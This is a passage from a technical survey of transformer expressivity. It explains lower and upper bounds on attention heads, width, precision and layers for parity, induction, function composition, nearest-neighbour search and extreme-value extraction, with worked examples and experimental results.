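For functions that are not symmetric, the polynomial's degree is only a lower limit on the number of heads. A separate search by the same model found an example with ten bits in two groups of five. Each bit is written as +1 or −1, and the function is 1 if the product of the two groups' sums, minus three times the sum of the five products of matching bits, is positive. That expression is a polynomial of degree 2, but two heads cannot compute the function. F has to come from fractions whose divisors are all positive, so heads cannot produce every polynomial of degree 2.

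### How much width and precision can help

Extra width does not help with parity. Rajaraman and colleagues' compactness theorem limits how much it can help with other functions. For any function with a yes-or-no answer, a model with k heads never needs more than 2k + 1 embedding dimensions. If two heads cannot compute such a function in five dimensions, adding more dimensions will not help.

The model uses very little of each token's vector. Since "?" is always the same, each head has only one query, and the dot product with this query determines a token's score. Each head's output affects the answer along only one direction, so a second dot product determines the token's contribution. With two directions per head, k heads use 2k directions. Any part of a token's vector perpendicular to all of them has no effect, so we can delete it. The proof adds one dimension so that "?" can still produce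 the right queries.

With L possible answers, the bound becomes kL + 1, which can be far more dimensions than needed. Two heads solve endpoint selection in five dimensions for any number of vertices, although the bound grows with the number of vertices. For parity, three dimensions are enough for any number of bits, one each for 0, 1 and "?". The construction in the paper has k + 3 dimensions, but the other k hold positions, which the computation doesn't use. Every head can have width 1, and only the number of heads has to grow with the input.

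The theorem also bounds the useful precision, but this bound is far weaker in practice. The number of bits it allows per weight grows exponentially with roughly the number of heads times the input length. The bound rules out functions that need infinite precision, but a real model might still compute more with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. A 32-bit format is already too coarse for the ten-head parity construction.

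### Heads for an arbitrary function

Any function of n bits is a sum of products of bits with whole-number coefficients. For example, XOR is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Rajaraman and colleagues use one head for each product. There are 2ⁿ possible products, so 2ⁿ heads are enough for any function.

Such a head has to detect whether all the bits in its product are 1. The token "?" writes 1 and the bits write nothing. Suppose the attention scores from "?" are −10 for "?" itself, 0 for a 0 inside the product, −20 for a 1 inside the product, and −40 or less for bits outside it. If all the bits in the product are 1, "?" gets nearly all the attention and the head writes almost exactly 1. A single 0 draws the attention away, and the head then writes less than 0.0001. This is the blocking mechanism from the four-string task. The scores must become more extreme as n grows, because the small errors of many heads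 add up.

Most functions need nearly this many heads. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this by counting, as Claude Shannon did for electrical circuits in 1949. A k-head model's behavior on n bits depends only on a list of numbers whose length is proportional to kn. Its answer for each input is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most k + 1 in those numbers. A classical theorem limits how many combinations of signs such polynomials can have, so k heads can compute at most 2^(Ckn²) different functions, for some constant C. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions of n bits, so k must be at least of order 2ⁿ/n² for k heads to compute more than a vanishing fraction of them.

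For 20 bits, 2ⁿ is about a million and 2ⁿ/n² is about 2,600, though the unknown constant makes the second figure only a rough guide. The counting argument doesn't produce an example of a function that needs exponentially many heads, and Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether anyone can name a natural one. Parity uses far fewer heads, one for each of the n bits.

### More powerful readouts

The requirement of one head per bit assumes a linear readout. Hsu and Xu allow the readout to be a polynomial of degree D in the heads' combined output, and prove that the number of heads times D must be at least n, the number of bits. They also construct models that reach this limit. For twelve bits, a model can use twelve heads with a linear readout, three heads with a readout of degree 4, or one head with a readout of degree 12.

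Hsu's *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (May 2026) had already proved a looser version, in which the product only has to be at least n/4. The bound is looser partly because Hsu's readout can be a ratio of two polynomials, and partly because Hsu's model answers at the last bit instead of at a fixed token. The query then also depends on a bit, so each term can depend on two bits instead of one.

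For two bits, this freedom reduces the number of heads needed from two to one. A single head can attend to the first bit when the two bits differ and to the last bit when they are equal, writing +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. With a linear readout, this freedom saves at most one head for any number of bits n. Fixing the last bit also fixes the query, and the model still has to compute the parity of the other n − 1 bits, which takes n − 1 heads.

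A feed-forward layer can replace heads in the same way as a polynomial. One head that attends equally to all bits outputs the fraction of ones, c/n. A feed-forward layer can turn this into the parity with a zigzag function that goes up and down once for every two values of c. A layer of ReLU neurons needs about n neurons to do this, because each neuron can add only one bend. Hsu proves that, for feed-forward networks of fixed depth, the number of heads times the network's width raised to the power of its depth must grow almost in proportion to n, unless the margin becomes extremely small.

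In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) had already shown in February that a one-layer transformer of fixed size cannot compute parity for inputs of every length, even with a feed-forward layer. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. Parity of n bits has an average sensitivity of n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For a fixed one-layer transformer, average sensitivity grows no faster than √n times a power of log n. Majority comes close to this limit. For 10,000 bits, the average sensitivity of majority is about 80, while that of parity is 10,000.

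This result applies to more realistic models than the exact theorem does, but it doesn't specify how many heads a particular input length requires. A one-layer model might compute parity up to some length and fail only on longer inputs.

### A second layer

With two layers, the number of heads no longer has to grow with the number of bits. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that computes parity for any length. By the second layer, the model has counted the ones and marked the position whose number equals the count, so an input with seven ones has a mark at position 7. One head in the second layer attends slightly more to odd positions, and another attends slightly more to even ones. The first head's reading of the mark minus the second's is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even.

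The model can compute parity with so few heads because its position vectors already distinguish odd positions from even ones, and it only has to look up the answer at the right position. A single attention layer cannot do this, because it would need the finished count to determine where to attend.

Together with the February impossibility proof, this construction shows that two layers are the minimum for a transformer of fixed size. But the two-layer solution requires position vectors that depend on the length of the whole input, which is unavailable while a language model is still processing that input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues remove this requirement with a four-layer construction that uses ordinary softmax attention, works when each position can attend only to earlier ones, and needs no layer normalisation. Like the two-layer construction, it finds the position whose number equals the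 count and checks whether that position is odd or even.

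## Finding what followed an earlier token: the size needed in one layer and in two

In the induction task, a model must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that came after it. After "Harriet Vane met Harriet", the answer is "Vane". Elhage and colleagues reported in 2021 that small two-layer attention-only models combined heads from different layers mainly to do this, and they called the resulting mechanism an induction head. Two layers with one head each can solve the task for text of almost any length, but a single layer has to grow as the text gets longer.

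### A previous-token head and a matching head

In the sequence D A C B A, the current token is the second A, the earlier A is at position 2, and the answer is the C at position 3. A head at the last position can easily find the earlier A, because its query can match the key of any token identical to the current one. But position 2 has no information about the C that follows it, so the head needs to attend to position 3. In the first layer, nothing at position 3 indicates that the token before it was A.

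In the two-layer circuit, the first layer's head uses only the position vectors to attend from each position to the one before it. It copies the previous token into a separate part of the residual stream at the current position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | D | A | C | B | A |
| Copy of the previous token | – | D | A | C | B |

The head in the second layer takes its query from the current token and its keys from the copies. At position 5 the query is A, and only position 3 has a copy of A, so position 3 gets nearly all the attention. The OV circuit reads the token at position 3 rather than the copy, and raises the logit of C.

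The match's score must be about 11.5 higher than the others to get 99% of the attention among 1,000 positions, and the required gap grows only as the logarithm of the sequence length. If A has occurred several times, a bonus for later positions gives the most recent match the highest score. The scores then grow in proportion to the length, so the number of bits needed to store them grows as the logarithm of the length.

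Nived Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, give a version without the bonus, which attends equally to all matches and outputs how often each token came next. With a vocabulary of S tokens, its embedding needs 3S + 2 dimensions to hold the current token, the copy and the output. They also trained a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer on random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Training found the same solution as the construction, with the first layer attending almost entirely to the previous symbol at almost every position, whatever the sequence was.

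### One layer as a message from Alice to Bob

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if H·d·p, the product of head count, embedding dimension and precision, grows at least in proportion to the sequence length n, even with an alphabet of three symbols. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and about log n bits of precision, as long as the alphabet has at most n symbols.

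The proof turns any one-layer model that solves the task into a way for two people, Alice and Bob, to solve a different problem. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number i from 1 to k. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing i, and Bob must then name bit i. The message must be at least k bits long. If it were shorter, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them at any position where they differ.

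To use the transformer, Alice and Bob build a sequence together. Alice's bits go in the even positions. Bob puts "?" directly before bit i and 0 in the other odd positions, and the sequence ends with another "?". If Alice has 1011 and Bob has i = 3, the sequence is

0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

The only earlier "?" comes directly before Alice's third bit, so a model that solves the induction task outputs that bit.

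Bob now has to compute the model's output at the last position while knowing only half the tokens. The query there always comes from "?", so Alice can compute the attention scores of her tokens without knowing i. For one head, let Z_A be the sum of the exponentiated scores of Alice's tokens and r_A the weighted average of what the head writes for them. Let Z_B and r_B be the same quantities for the other tokens. The head's output is

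(Z_A r_A + Z_B r_B) / (Z_A + Z_B)

Alice therefore needs to send only r_A and Z_A. For example, if Z_A = 3, Z_B = 1, and one coordinate has an average of 0.2 for Alice's tokens and 1 for Bob's, the output in that coordinate is (3 × 0.2 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.4. This calculation is the same however many tokens Alice has.

Each head thus lets Alice send d + 1 numbers, d for the average and one for the sum. Sanford and colleagues show that a fixed multiple of p bits per number is precise enough. The whole message then has at most C·H·d·p bits for some constant C, and it needs at least k = (n − 1)/2, so

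H·d·p ≥ (n − 1)/(2C)

A feed-forward layer after the attention does not help, however large it is, because Bob can compute it without further information. The argument fails with a second attention layer because, after the first layer, the vectors at Alice's positions can depend on Bob's tokens, so Alice can no longer compute her part alone.

The bound assumes every head has the full width d. If the value vectors have length d_head, Alice can send those instead, which takes d_head + 1 numbers per head. With the usual choice d_head = d/H, she sends only d + H numbers for all the heads together. Dividing the same width among more heads therefore barely increases what one layer can pass on.

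### The bound for conditional 3-grams

*Transformers on Markov Data* also has a bound without an unknown constant. In this task, the model looks at the last two symbols and estimates how often each symbol has followed that pair so far. With the predicted symbol, this makes a 3-gram. For a sequence of length T over three symbols, a one-layer model whose estimates are always within 1/(3T) of the true frequency must satisfy

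2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3

Alice and Bob now each have a string of m bits marking the members of a set, and they want to know whether their sets overlap. In the worst case they must exchange at least m bits, even if they can send messages back and forth. They build a sequence from blocks of three symbols: a 2, one of Alice's bits and the matching bit of Bob's. They end the sequence with 2 1. Earlier in the sequence, "2 1" is followed by another 1 exactly where both of them have a 1. The estimated frequency of 1 after "2 1" is therefore zero if the sets do not overlap, and at least 1/T if they do.

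The conversation has four steps:

1. For each head, Alice sends the logarithm of her summed exponentiated scores, which takes pH bits.
2. Bob adds the scores of the other tokens and sends back the total for each head, which takes another pH bits.
3. Alice now knows the final attention weights of her tokens, so she can add up the contributions of all heads before sending them. The result is one vector of d numbers, or dp bits, however many heads there are.
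4. Bob computes the model's output and sends Alice the answer, which is one bit.

The total, 2pH + dp + 1 bits, must be at least m = T/3 − 1, which gives the bound. Sanford and colleagues could not let Bob reply this way, because in their problem Bob could send i.

With T = 3,000 and p = 16, the bound becomes 32H + 16d + 2 ≥ 1,000, so 2H + d must be at least 63. A model with one head needs an embedding dimension of at least 61, and a model with 16 heads needs at least 31. With a second layer, the dimension does not have to grow with T. A two-layer attention-only construction in the same paper uses two heads in the first layer and 15 dimensions for this task. Its precision grows only as log T, although the guarantee on its error is of order 1/T.

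### Function composition with unlimited precision

Neither argument applies to a model with unlimited precision, because a single real number can hold any number of bits. In *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, Kozachinskiy (2024) introduced a proof method that does not count bits and applied it to function composition. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou introduced this task, in which the input lists the values φ(1), φ(2), …, φ(n) of a function and the model must output φ(φ(1)). For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, the first entry is 3 and the third entry is 4, so the answer is 4. Finding out who won a Nobel Prize in the year a certain singer was born has the same structure.

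Kozachinskiy considers only lists in which the first entry is a pointer from 2 to n and every other entry is 1 or 2. The model only has to decide whether φ(φ(1)) is 1, which means checking whether the entry at the pointer is 1. It answers at a separate token with a fixed query, so one head's output again splits into two parts:

(x + y)/(s + t)

Here x and s depend only on the pointer, and y and t depend only on the other entries. Since y has d coordinates and t is one number, we can think of the model as a function with d + 1 adjustable settings that takes a pointer and outputs yes or no.

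If the model is always right, the settings can produce every possible pattern of answers. With n = 4 there are three pointers, and the eight ways of filling the other entries produce all eight patterns of yes and no. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) of a family of yes-or-no functions is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every pattern. Here it is at least n − 1.

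A 1995 theorem by Goldberg and Jerrum shows that a machine with few settings that uses few arithmetic operations and comparisons has a small VC dimension, even if its settings are real numbers with infinitely many digits. A single number can store the whole list, but a short calculation cannot read an arbitrary digit from it. Therefore, either the embedding dimension or the size of the feed-forward network must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n.

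The proof replaces the limit on precision with a limit on the feed-forward network. Kozachinskiy explains that some limit of this kind is necessary, because with unlimited precision a single head followed by a large enough network can compute anything. The theorem doesn't specify the power of n, so it gives no minimum size for a particular length.

For some tasks, the limit on precision was essential to the earlier bounds. Take a string of bits whose first half is a₁ … a_k and whose second half, read backwards, is b₁ … b_k. The string is a palindrome exactly when

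(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂)/10 + (a₃ − b₃)/100 + …

is zero. One head of constant width can compute a multiple of this sum if it has roughly as many bits of precision as the string has symbols, and a small feed-forward network can check whether the result is zero. With much lower precision, the embedding dimension must grow as a power of the length.

In *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to any number of heads. For function composition, the embedding dimension, the head count or the size of the feed-forward network must grow as a power of n. The theorem also covers the induction task, because the sequences of Sanford and colleagues produce all 2^k patterns of answers if we treat Alice's bits as the settings and i as the input.

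The separate answer token is essential here, as it was for endpoint selection. *Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) compares two versions of Index Lookup, the task of returning bit i of a string. If i is the last token and supplies the query, one small layer is enough, as before. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple construction that scores position j by a multiple of 2ij − j², which is highest at j = i. If i comes first and the model answers at a separate last token, a small model needs two layers. In the training runs in *Indexing*, one-layer transformers consistently failed at this second version with 64 bits.

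### Models wider than the bounds

The 3-gram bound rules out few models of ordinary size. For a model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, it applies only to sequences longer than about 38,000 symbols. It is also a worst-case bound and holds only for very accurate estimates. At T = 3,000, the permitted error is about 0.01 percentage points, so a one-layer model could be right to within 1% on every sequence without contradicting the theorem.

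Once a single layer is larger than the lower bounds require, what it can do depends on its feed-forward network. If every position has its own coordinates, a head that attends equally to all positions can write the entire sequence into its output, and a large enough feed-forward network can then find the answer. For three symbols, this takes a number of dimensions proportional to n and about log n bits of precision, so the lower bound of Sanford and colleagues is at most a logarithmic factor below a size that is sufficient.

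Without a feed-forward layer, a single head fails at any width, even on five-token sequences such as "? 1 0 0 ?", because these lead to the same four contradictory requirements as endpoint selection. It is unclear how many heads would be enough for longer sequences. Rajaraman and colleagues use their parity argument to show that a model that has to repeat the lookup several times needs at least one head per lookup, though the known constructions use exponentially many.

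Sanford and colleagues also cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues, who had difficulty training one-layer models on the induction task but succeeded with two layers.

### Longer contexts and more layers

Two layers can also match a longer context by finding earlier places where the last k tokens occurred in the same order. The simplest construction has k heads in the first layer, one for each distance back. *Transformers on Markov Data* replaces them with heads that each attend to k tokens at once, with weights proportional to powers of 3. The weighted sum encodes the tokens and their order, much as a number encodes its digits. That construction has three layers with one head each. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces it to two layers, still with one head each, for any k.

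Both constructions use extra precision in place of extra heads: they need layer normalisation, feed-forward layers and a number of bits of precision that grows as k + log T. In training, two layers with one head each learned contexts of up to four symbols, and three layers learned contexts of eight, the longest that Nived Rajaraman and colleagues tried.

A second layer also helps with larger tasks. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) considers depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph as far as it goes before backtracking. For dense graphs with N vertices, a single layer needs H·d·p of order N² bits, but with two layers, each needs only about N log N. For 1,000 vertices, ignoring constants, that is roughly a million bits for the single layer compared with ten thousand for each of the two.

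Proving that several layers are not enough is much harder. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) does so for any fixed number of layers L, without unproven conjectures. The task is a chain of L functions, each taking the previous result and one part of a query. The functions come first in the input, in reverse order of use, and the query comes last. If each position can attend only to earlier ones, nothing the model computes at the functions' positions can depend on the query. L layers then fail if H·d_head·p is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), whereas for L + 1 layers a size that grows only as a power of log n is enough.

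This theorem matters only for very long inputs. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, and one million, as a token count, raised to that power is about 1.06, which is smaller than H·d_head·p in any real model. The theorem would exclude a two-layer model with H·d_head·p = 1,000 only if the input had 10^768 tokens.

Chen and colleagues also assume limited precision, an assumption Dooley and colleagues removed in September 2026. They proved that the VC dimension of a transformer with a fixed number of layers, heads and dimensions grows no faster than n⁴, even with real-valued weights. The class of functions that depend only on how often each of six symbols occurs has a VC dimension that grows as n⁵, so no transformer of fixed size can compute all of them at every length.

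The proof doesn't identify a particular function that the model can't compute, and it gives no bound for induction or function composition. Dooley and colleagues point out that proving a strong enough bound on a specific task, for a fixed alphabet and a model in which every position can attend to every other, would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, because transformers can simulate a class of circuits whose limits are also unknown.

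## Searching a list: nearest neighbours and extreme values

In the induction task, a head must find an exact copy of the current token, and two dimensions are enough to recognise one. Searching is harder when the items are arbitrary vectors and none matches the query exactly. *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2025) studies the nearest-neighbour task, in which a model is given N vectors and a query vector y, all of length 1, and must return the listed vector closest to y. Semantic search does the same thing when it retrieves the document most similar to a question.

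### One head as wide as the embedding

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance ‖x − y‖² equals 2 − 2x·y, so the vector x closest to y is the one with the largest dot product x·y. A head can find it if its QK circuit is αI, the identity matrix multiplied by a large number α. Each listed vector x then has the attention score αx·y, and an OV circuit equal to the identity copies the highest-scoring vector to the output.

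Suppose x₁ = (1, 0, 0), x₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and y = (0.8, 0.36, 0.48). Their dot products with y are 0.8 and 0.6, so x₁ is closer to y. With α = 1, x₁ gets only 55% of the attention, but with α = 50 it gets more than 99.99%. At any finite α, vectors that are nearly tied still split the attention. Near-ties are rare among random vectors, though, so for a list of any length, a large enough α makes the average error as small as we like.

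The matrix αI has rank d, so the head must be as wide as the embedding. One-layer models with full-width heads learn this solution in training. Amsel and colleagues measured their QK circuits and found them very nearly a multiple of the identity, with a factor above 1,000.

### Why narrow heads do not add up to a wide one

Three heads of width 1 cannot compute a three-dimensional dot product by handling one coordinate each. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, but each head applies the softmax to its own scores before the layer adds the outputs. The layer therefore adds the results of three separate softmaxes instead of three partial scores.

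| | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for coordinate 1 | 0.8 | 0 | x₁ |
| Head for coordinate 2 | 0 | 0.216 | x₂ |
| Head for coordinate 3 | 0 | 0.384 | x₂ |
| One head of width 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | x₁ |

Two of the three narrow heads select the wrong vector, and the sum does not show that the first head selected its vector by a wide margin.

Amsel and colleagues proved that narrow heads can get around this only if there are many of them. Their lower bound covers lists of two vectors that are perpendicular to each other and otherwise random, with a random query. The heads in the proof are stronger than real ones. A head of width r computes its attention weights from only r numbers per listed vector, but it can use the whole query, apply any rule, copy complete vectors to the output, and work with unlimited precision.

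If the permitted mean squared error is at most of order 1/d, the number of heads must exceed

C · 2^(d − (r + 1) log₂(2d/r))

for some constant C. With d = 64, the power of 2 is about 270 million for heads of width 8 and 8,192 for heads of width 16. For heads of width 32 the exponent is −2, so the bound excludes nothing there.

The exponential growth depends on that strict error limit. For a fixed error, the required number of heads grows only as a power of d/r, with an exponent that rises as the error gets smaller. The proof shows why the growth rates differ. Choosing between x₁ and x₂ means computing a step function of (x₁ − x₂)·y, which Amsel and colleagues split into a linear part, a cubic part, a degree-5 part and so on. Each part spreads evenly over a set of basis functions. For d = 64, there are 64 basis functions in the linear part, 45,696 in the cubic part and about 10 million in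 the degree-5 part. A head of width 1 overlaps with only one in each part.

Relatively few narrow heads can recover the linear part. As in the regression task of He and colleagues, a pair of heads with small scores and opposite signs can isolate one coordinate's contribution. With two heads per coordinate and one more for the plain average of x₁ and x₂, this takes 129 heads for d = 64. Their mean squared error is about 0.18, compared with 0.5 for always returning the midpoint of the two vectors. Narrow heads can thus rebuild the dot product, but not the sharp choice that depends on it. Reducing the error below 0.18 requires the cubic part, which has tens of thousands of basis functions.

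A more complicated target adds and subtracts 2d² + 1 nearest-neighbour searches, each with a different bias. About 2d² full-width heads can compute it if the attention scores may include biases. Amsel and colleagues proved that with narrower heads, either the number of heads or the size of their output weights must be exponential in d − r to reach constant error.

All of these bounds assume vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction. Text does not meet this assumption, because its tokens come from a finite vocabulary. In Index Lookup, a width of order log N was enough because the vectors could be chosen in advance. Amsel and colleagues leave open how their result carries over to discrete inputs.

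### What extra layers change

A two-layer transformer can pick the closer of two vectors by majority vote among narrow heads. A random head of width 1 picks correctly slightly more than half the time, by a margin of order 1/√d, so the majority of many such heads is usually right. The second layer can then count the votes and look up the winner. The construction needs on the order of d³/ε² heads for an error of ε, plus two extra dimensions that label the vectors so that the second layer can tell the votes apart.

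It works only for lists of two items. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no transformer of fixed size with heads narrower than d can find nearest neighbours in lists of every length, however many layers it has.

Their experiments used complete transformers, with feed-forward layers and normalisation, on lists of 16 random vectors in 64 dimensions. For each vector, the model had to return the farthest vector in the list, because the nearest would be the vector itself. Among one-layer models, only those with heads of width 64 learned the task accurately. Even a model with 128 heads of width 32 failed, although it had 64 times as many attention parameters as a model with a single full-width head. The theorem does not rule out success at width 32, so either the bound is too loose or training failed to find a solution that exists.

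Extra layers helped the narrow heads, but even the best narrow model, with five layers and 128 heads of width 32 per layer, did no better than one layer with one full-width head. This comparison leaves out some five-layer models that trained badly. In two-layer models, the narrow heads also became less accurate as the list grew longer, while the full-width heads stayed accurate. These results are consistent with the conjecture but don't prove it.

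### The low-rank bottleneck outside the toy task

Concern about narrow heads dates to 2020, when Bhojanapalli and colleagues named the low-rank bottleneck. They proposed making every head as wide as the sequence is long, regardless of the number of heads, and reported that models with an embedding dimension of 512 could then match BERT-large, which has 1,024. Their theorem covered only the attention patterns of a single head, so it left open whether more heads could compensate for narrow ones. Designers mostly kept the old rule d_head = d/H. From the original transformer in 2017 to GPT-3 in 2020, the embedding dimension rose from 512 to 12,288, but the head width rose only from 64 to 128.

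Amsel and colleagues also found the bottleneck in a standard test of learning from examples, where a 12-layer transformer does linear regression on vectors of 20 numbers. They reran the original code and changed only the embedding dimension and the head count. At an embedding dimension of 48, models with one or two heads per layer (of width 48 or 24) were far more accurate than models with 8 or 16 heads (of width 6 or 3), although all had the same number of parameters.

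In *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025) kept eight heads per layer and varied their width. The error stayed high until the head width came close to the dimension of the input vectors. They proposed replacing W_QK with a structured matrix that has full rank but few parameters. For 1,024 dimensions, one such matrix has 65,536 parameters, as many as the query and key matrices of a width-32 head together, but its rank is 1,024 instead of 32. On the regression task, these matrices beat standard attention at every compute budget.

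Some evidence also comes from language models. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models from scratch, holding the product of head count and head width fixed. The table gives average scores out of 100 on retrieval tasks with texts of 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

| Head width | 0.6 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
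|---|---|---|
| 128 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
| 256 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| 512 | 41.2 | 50.9 |

In the smaller model, widening only the queries and keys to 512 gave a score of 37.8, while widening only the values gave 31.3. This is consistent with a bottleneck in choosing positions rather than in copying from them. Scores on short texts hardly changed. The evidence is thin because the smaller models varied by 4 to 8 points between runs and each larger model had only one run. Much of the benefit of wide heads also came through other parts of the model, which complicates the explanation. When Tokui and colleagues froze the attention matrices during long-text training, wide heads still gained about 7 points from that training and narrow ones gained nothing.

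However, *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) concludes that, for a fixed budget, many small heads can store more relations between tokens than fewer wide heads.

### Several extremes of one list

One narrow attention head can find the largest number in a list. If each number x gets the attention score βx with a large β, nearly all the attention goes to the maximum. For T numbers between 0 and 1, the output falls short of the maximum by at most (T − 1)/(eβ), which is less than 0.004 for 100 numbers and β = 10,000. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) analyses small one-layer, one-head models trained on this task.

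Two heads can compute the maximum plus the minimum of a list, one with scores βx and the other with −βx. For the list 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, they return 0.9 and 0.2, which sum to 1.1. The same idea extends to any number of extremes, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) uses m heads of width 2 to compute m different maxima.

With one head, the two extremes have to share the same attention. We could use a score that is high at both ends of the range, for example 100(x − 0.5)². In the list above, 0.9 scores 16 and 0.2 scores 9, so 0.9 gets 99.9% of the attention and the output is 0.8994. If we replace 0.2 with 0.3, the output becomes 0.9000. The right answer changes by 0.1 but the head's output changes by only 0.0006, so the feed-forward layer would have to magnify the difference about 160 times.

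### Fewer heads than extremes

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025) formalised this difficulty as a theorem in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*. Their target functions combine D features of a list of T items. Each feature is the minimum of some function over at least a quarter of the positions, and a maximum counts as the minimum of the negated values. The model has one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network, and its error must stay below ε on every list.

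With D heads of width 2, the number of parameters needed grows as 1/ε^γ, where γ depends on how complicated the functions are but not on T. With s heads of width n, where s is less than D, the model needs at least on the order of 1/ε^k parameters, with

k = (T/4 − s − D + 1) / ((n + 1)s + 1) − 1

Because k grows in proportion to T, the number of parameters grows exponentially with the length of the list. Take the maximum plus the minimum with a single head of width 2. For 128 items k is 6.5, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 90. For 1,024 items k is 62.5, and halving the error multiplies it by 6.5 × 10¹⁸. (Formally, the theorem requires each feature's function to curve upwards at its minimum, which a plain maximum or minimum does not. The proof only uses a stretch near the minimum where the function changes steadily, so it covers this case.)

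The proof is a counting argument. Each head attends most to one kind of item, so with fewer heads than extremes, at least one extreme is not the main focus of any head. Yu and colleagues place many items near that extreme and vary them in steps of about ε, which gives on the order of (1/ε)^T₀ different lists, where T₀ is roughly a quarter of T. As in the messages from Alice to Bob, n + 1 numbers per head capture everything the attention layer passes on about these items. When the lists are long, there are more of them than distinguishable outputs, so some pair of lists whose right answers differ by at least 3ε must produce attention outputs that differ by only about ε^(k+1). The feed-forward network then has to distinguish them.

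This last step depends on the assumption that no weight in the network exceeds 1. Magnifying a tiny difference takes many neurons if the weights are small, but few if they are huge. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential bound disappears if the weights may grow extremely large, or if the neurons switch abruptly between 0 and 1. The theorem establishes that missing heads force the network to be very steep, which takes many neurons with ordinary weights.

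A single head can avoid the problem, as in the induction task, if the embedding has separate coordinates for every item, so that the head's output contains the whole list. A five-layer feed-forward network can then find the extremes with a number of parameters that grows only as 1/ε^(1+γ). Yu and colleagues call this memorising the sequence, meaning that the head's output stores the current list, not training examples, so the method works on new lists. But the embedding must widen with every item added, and 128 items of four numbers each take 512 dimensions.

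### Four maxima with one to five heads

Yu and colleagues tested the prediction by training one-layer models on lists of random four-dimensional vectors. The models had to find the maximum value in each list along each of four different fixed directions, then add the four maxima. Each head had width 8. The table gives the mean squared error on new lists, divided by the variance of the correct answers and averaged over training runs.

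| Heads | 8 items | 32 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.110 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.0073 | 0.0094 | 0.0147 |
| 3 | 0.00069 | 0.00091 | 0.0016 |
| 4 | 0.000061 | 0.000048 | 0.000005 |
| 5 | 0.000034 | 0.000005 | 0.000004 |

With one to three heads, the error roughly doubled as the list grew from 8 to 128 items, but with four heads it fell. Adding heads of width 8 also makes the model wider, so Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the total width held at about 32. For 128 items, the error was 0.00048 with three heads and 0.0000006 with four, so the gain comes from the fourth head rather than the added width. When the task used three maxima instead of four, the error dropped at three heads.

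The jump fits the intuition behind the theorem better than the theorem itself. For three heads of width 8 and four maxima, the formula for k gives a negative number at every length tested, so the bound is vacuous there. Even with three heads, the model still accounts for more than 99.8% of the variance.

Adding layers can make up for having fewer heads per layer. A two-layer model with two heads per layer solved the four-maxima task about as well as the one-layer, four-head model in the original experiment. Yu and colleagues conjecture that the number of layers times the number of heads per layer must be at least D.

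They also looked for the same transition in real data. In a two-layer model that picks the passage answering a search query from 64 candidates, accuracy on the training queries rose from 15% with one head to 99% with 12, and beyond about 12 heads it hardly depended on the number of candidates. They took this as a sign that the task has about 12 features, but accuracy on new queries, which was 13% with one head and 9% with 12, does not support that interpretation. Each extra head also added parameters, so training accuracy may have risen only because larger models memorise 28,000 queries more easily. An image-classification test has a similar weakness, since training accuracy kept rising up to 24 heads while accuracy on new images peaked at around 8 to 11 heads and then fell.

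### Width for one choice, heads for several

The nearest-neighbour task requires choosing one item from the list based on d numbers at once. Splitting those numbers among heads fails because each head computes its attention weights before the layer adds the heads' outputs. The extremes task requires several choices, each based on a single number. A head has only one set of attention weights, so widening it does not help unless it becomes wide enough to store the whole list.

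The usual rule d_head = d/H forces designers to choose between finding nearest neighbours and extracting many extremes. In a layer with 64 dimensions, it fixes head count times head width at 64. A single head of width 64 can find the nearest neighbour in a list of any length, but can efficiently extract only one extreme. With 32 heads of width 2, the layer can extract 32 extremes, but by the bound of Amsel and colleagues, finding nearest neighbours to high accuracy would take on the order of 2⁴⁶ such heads.

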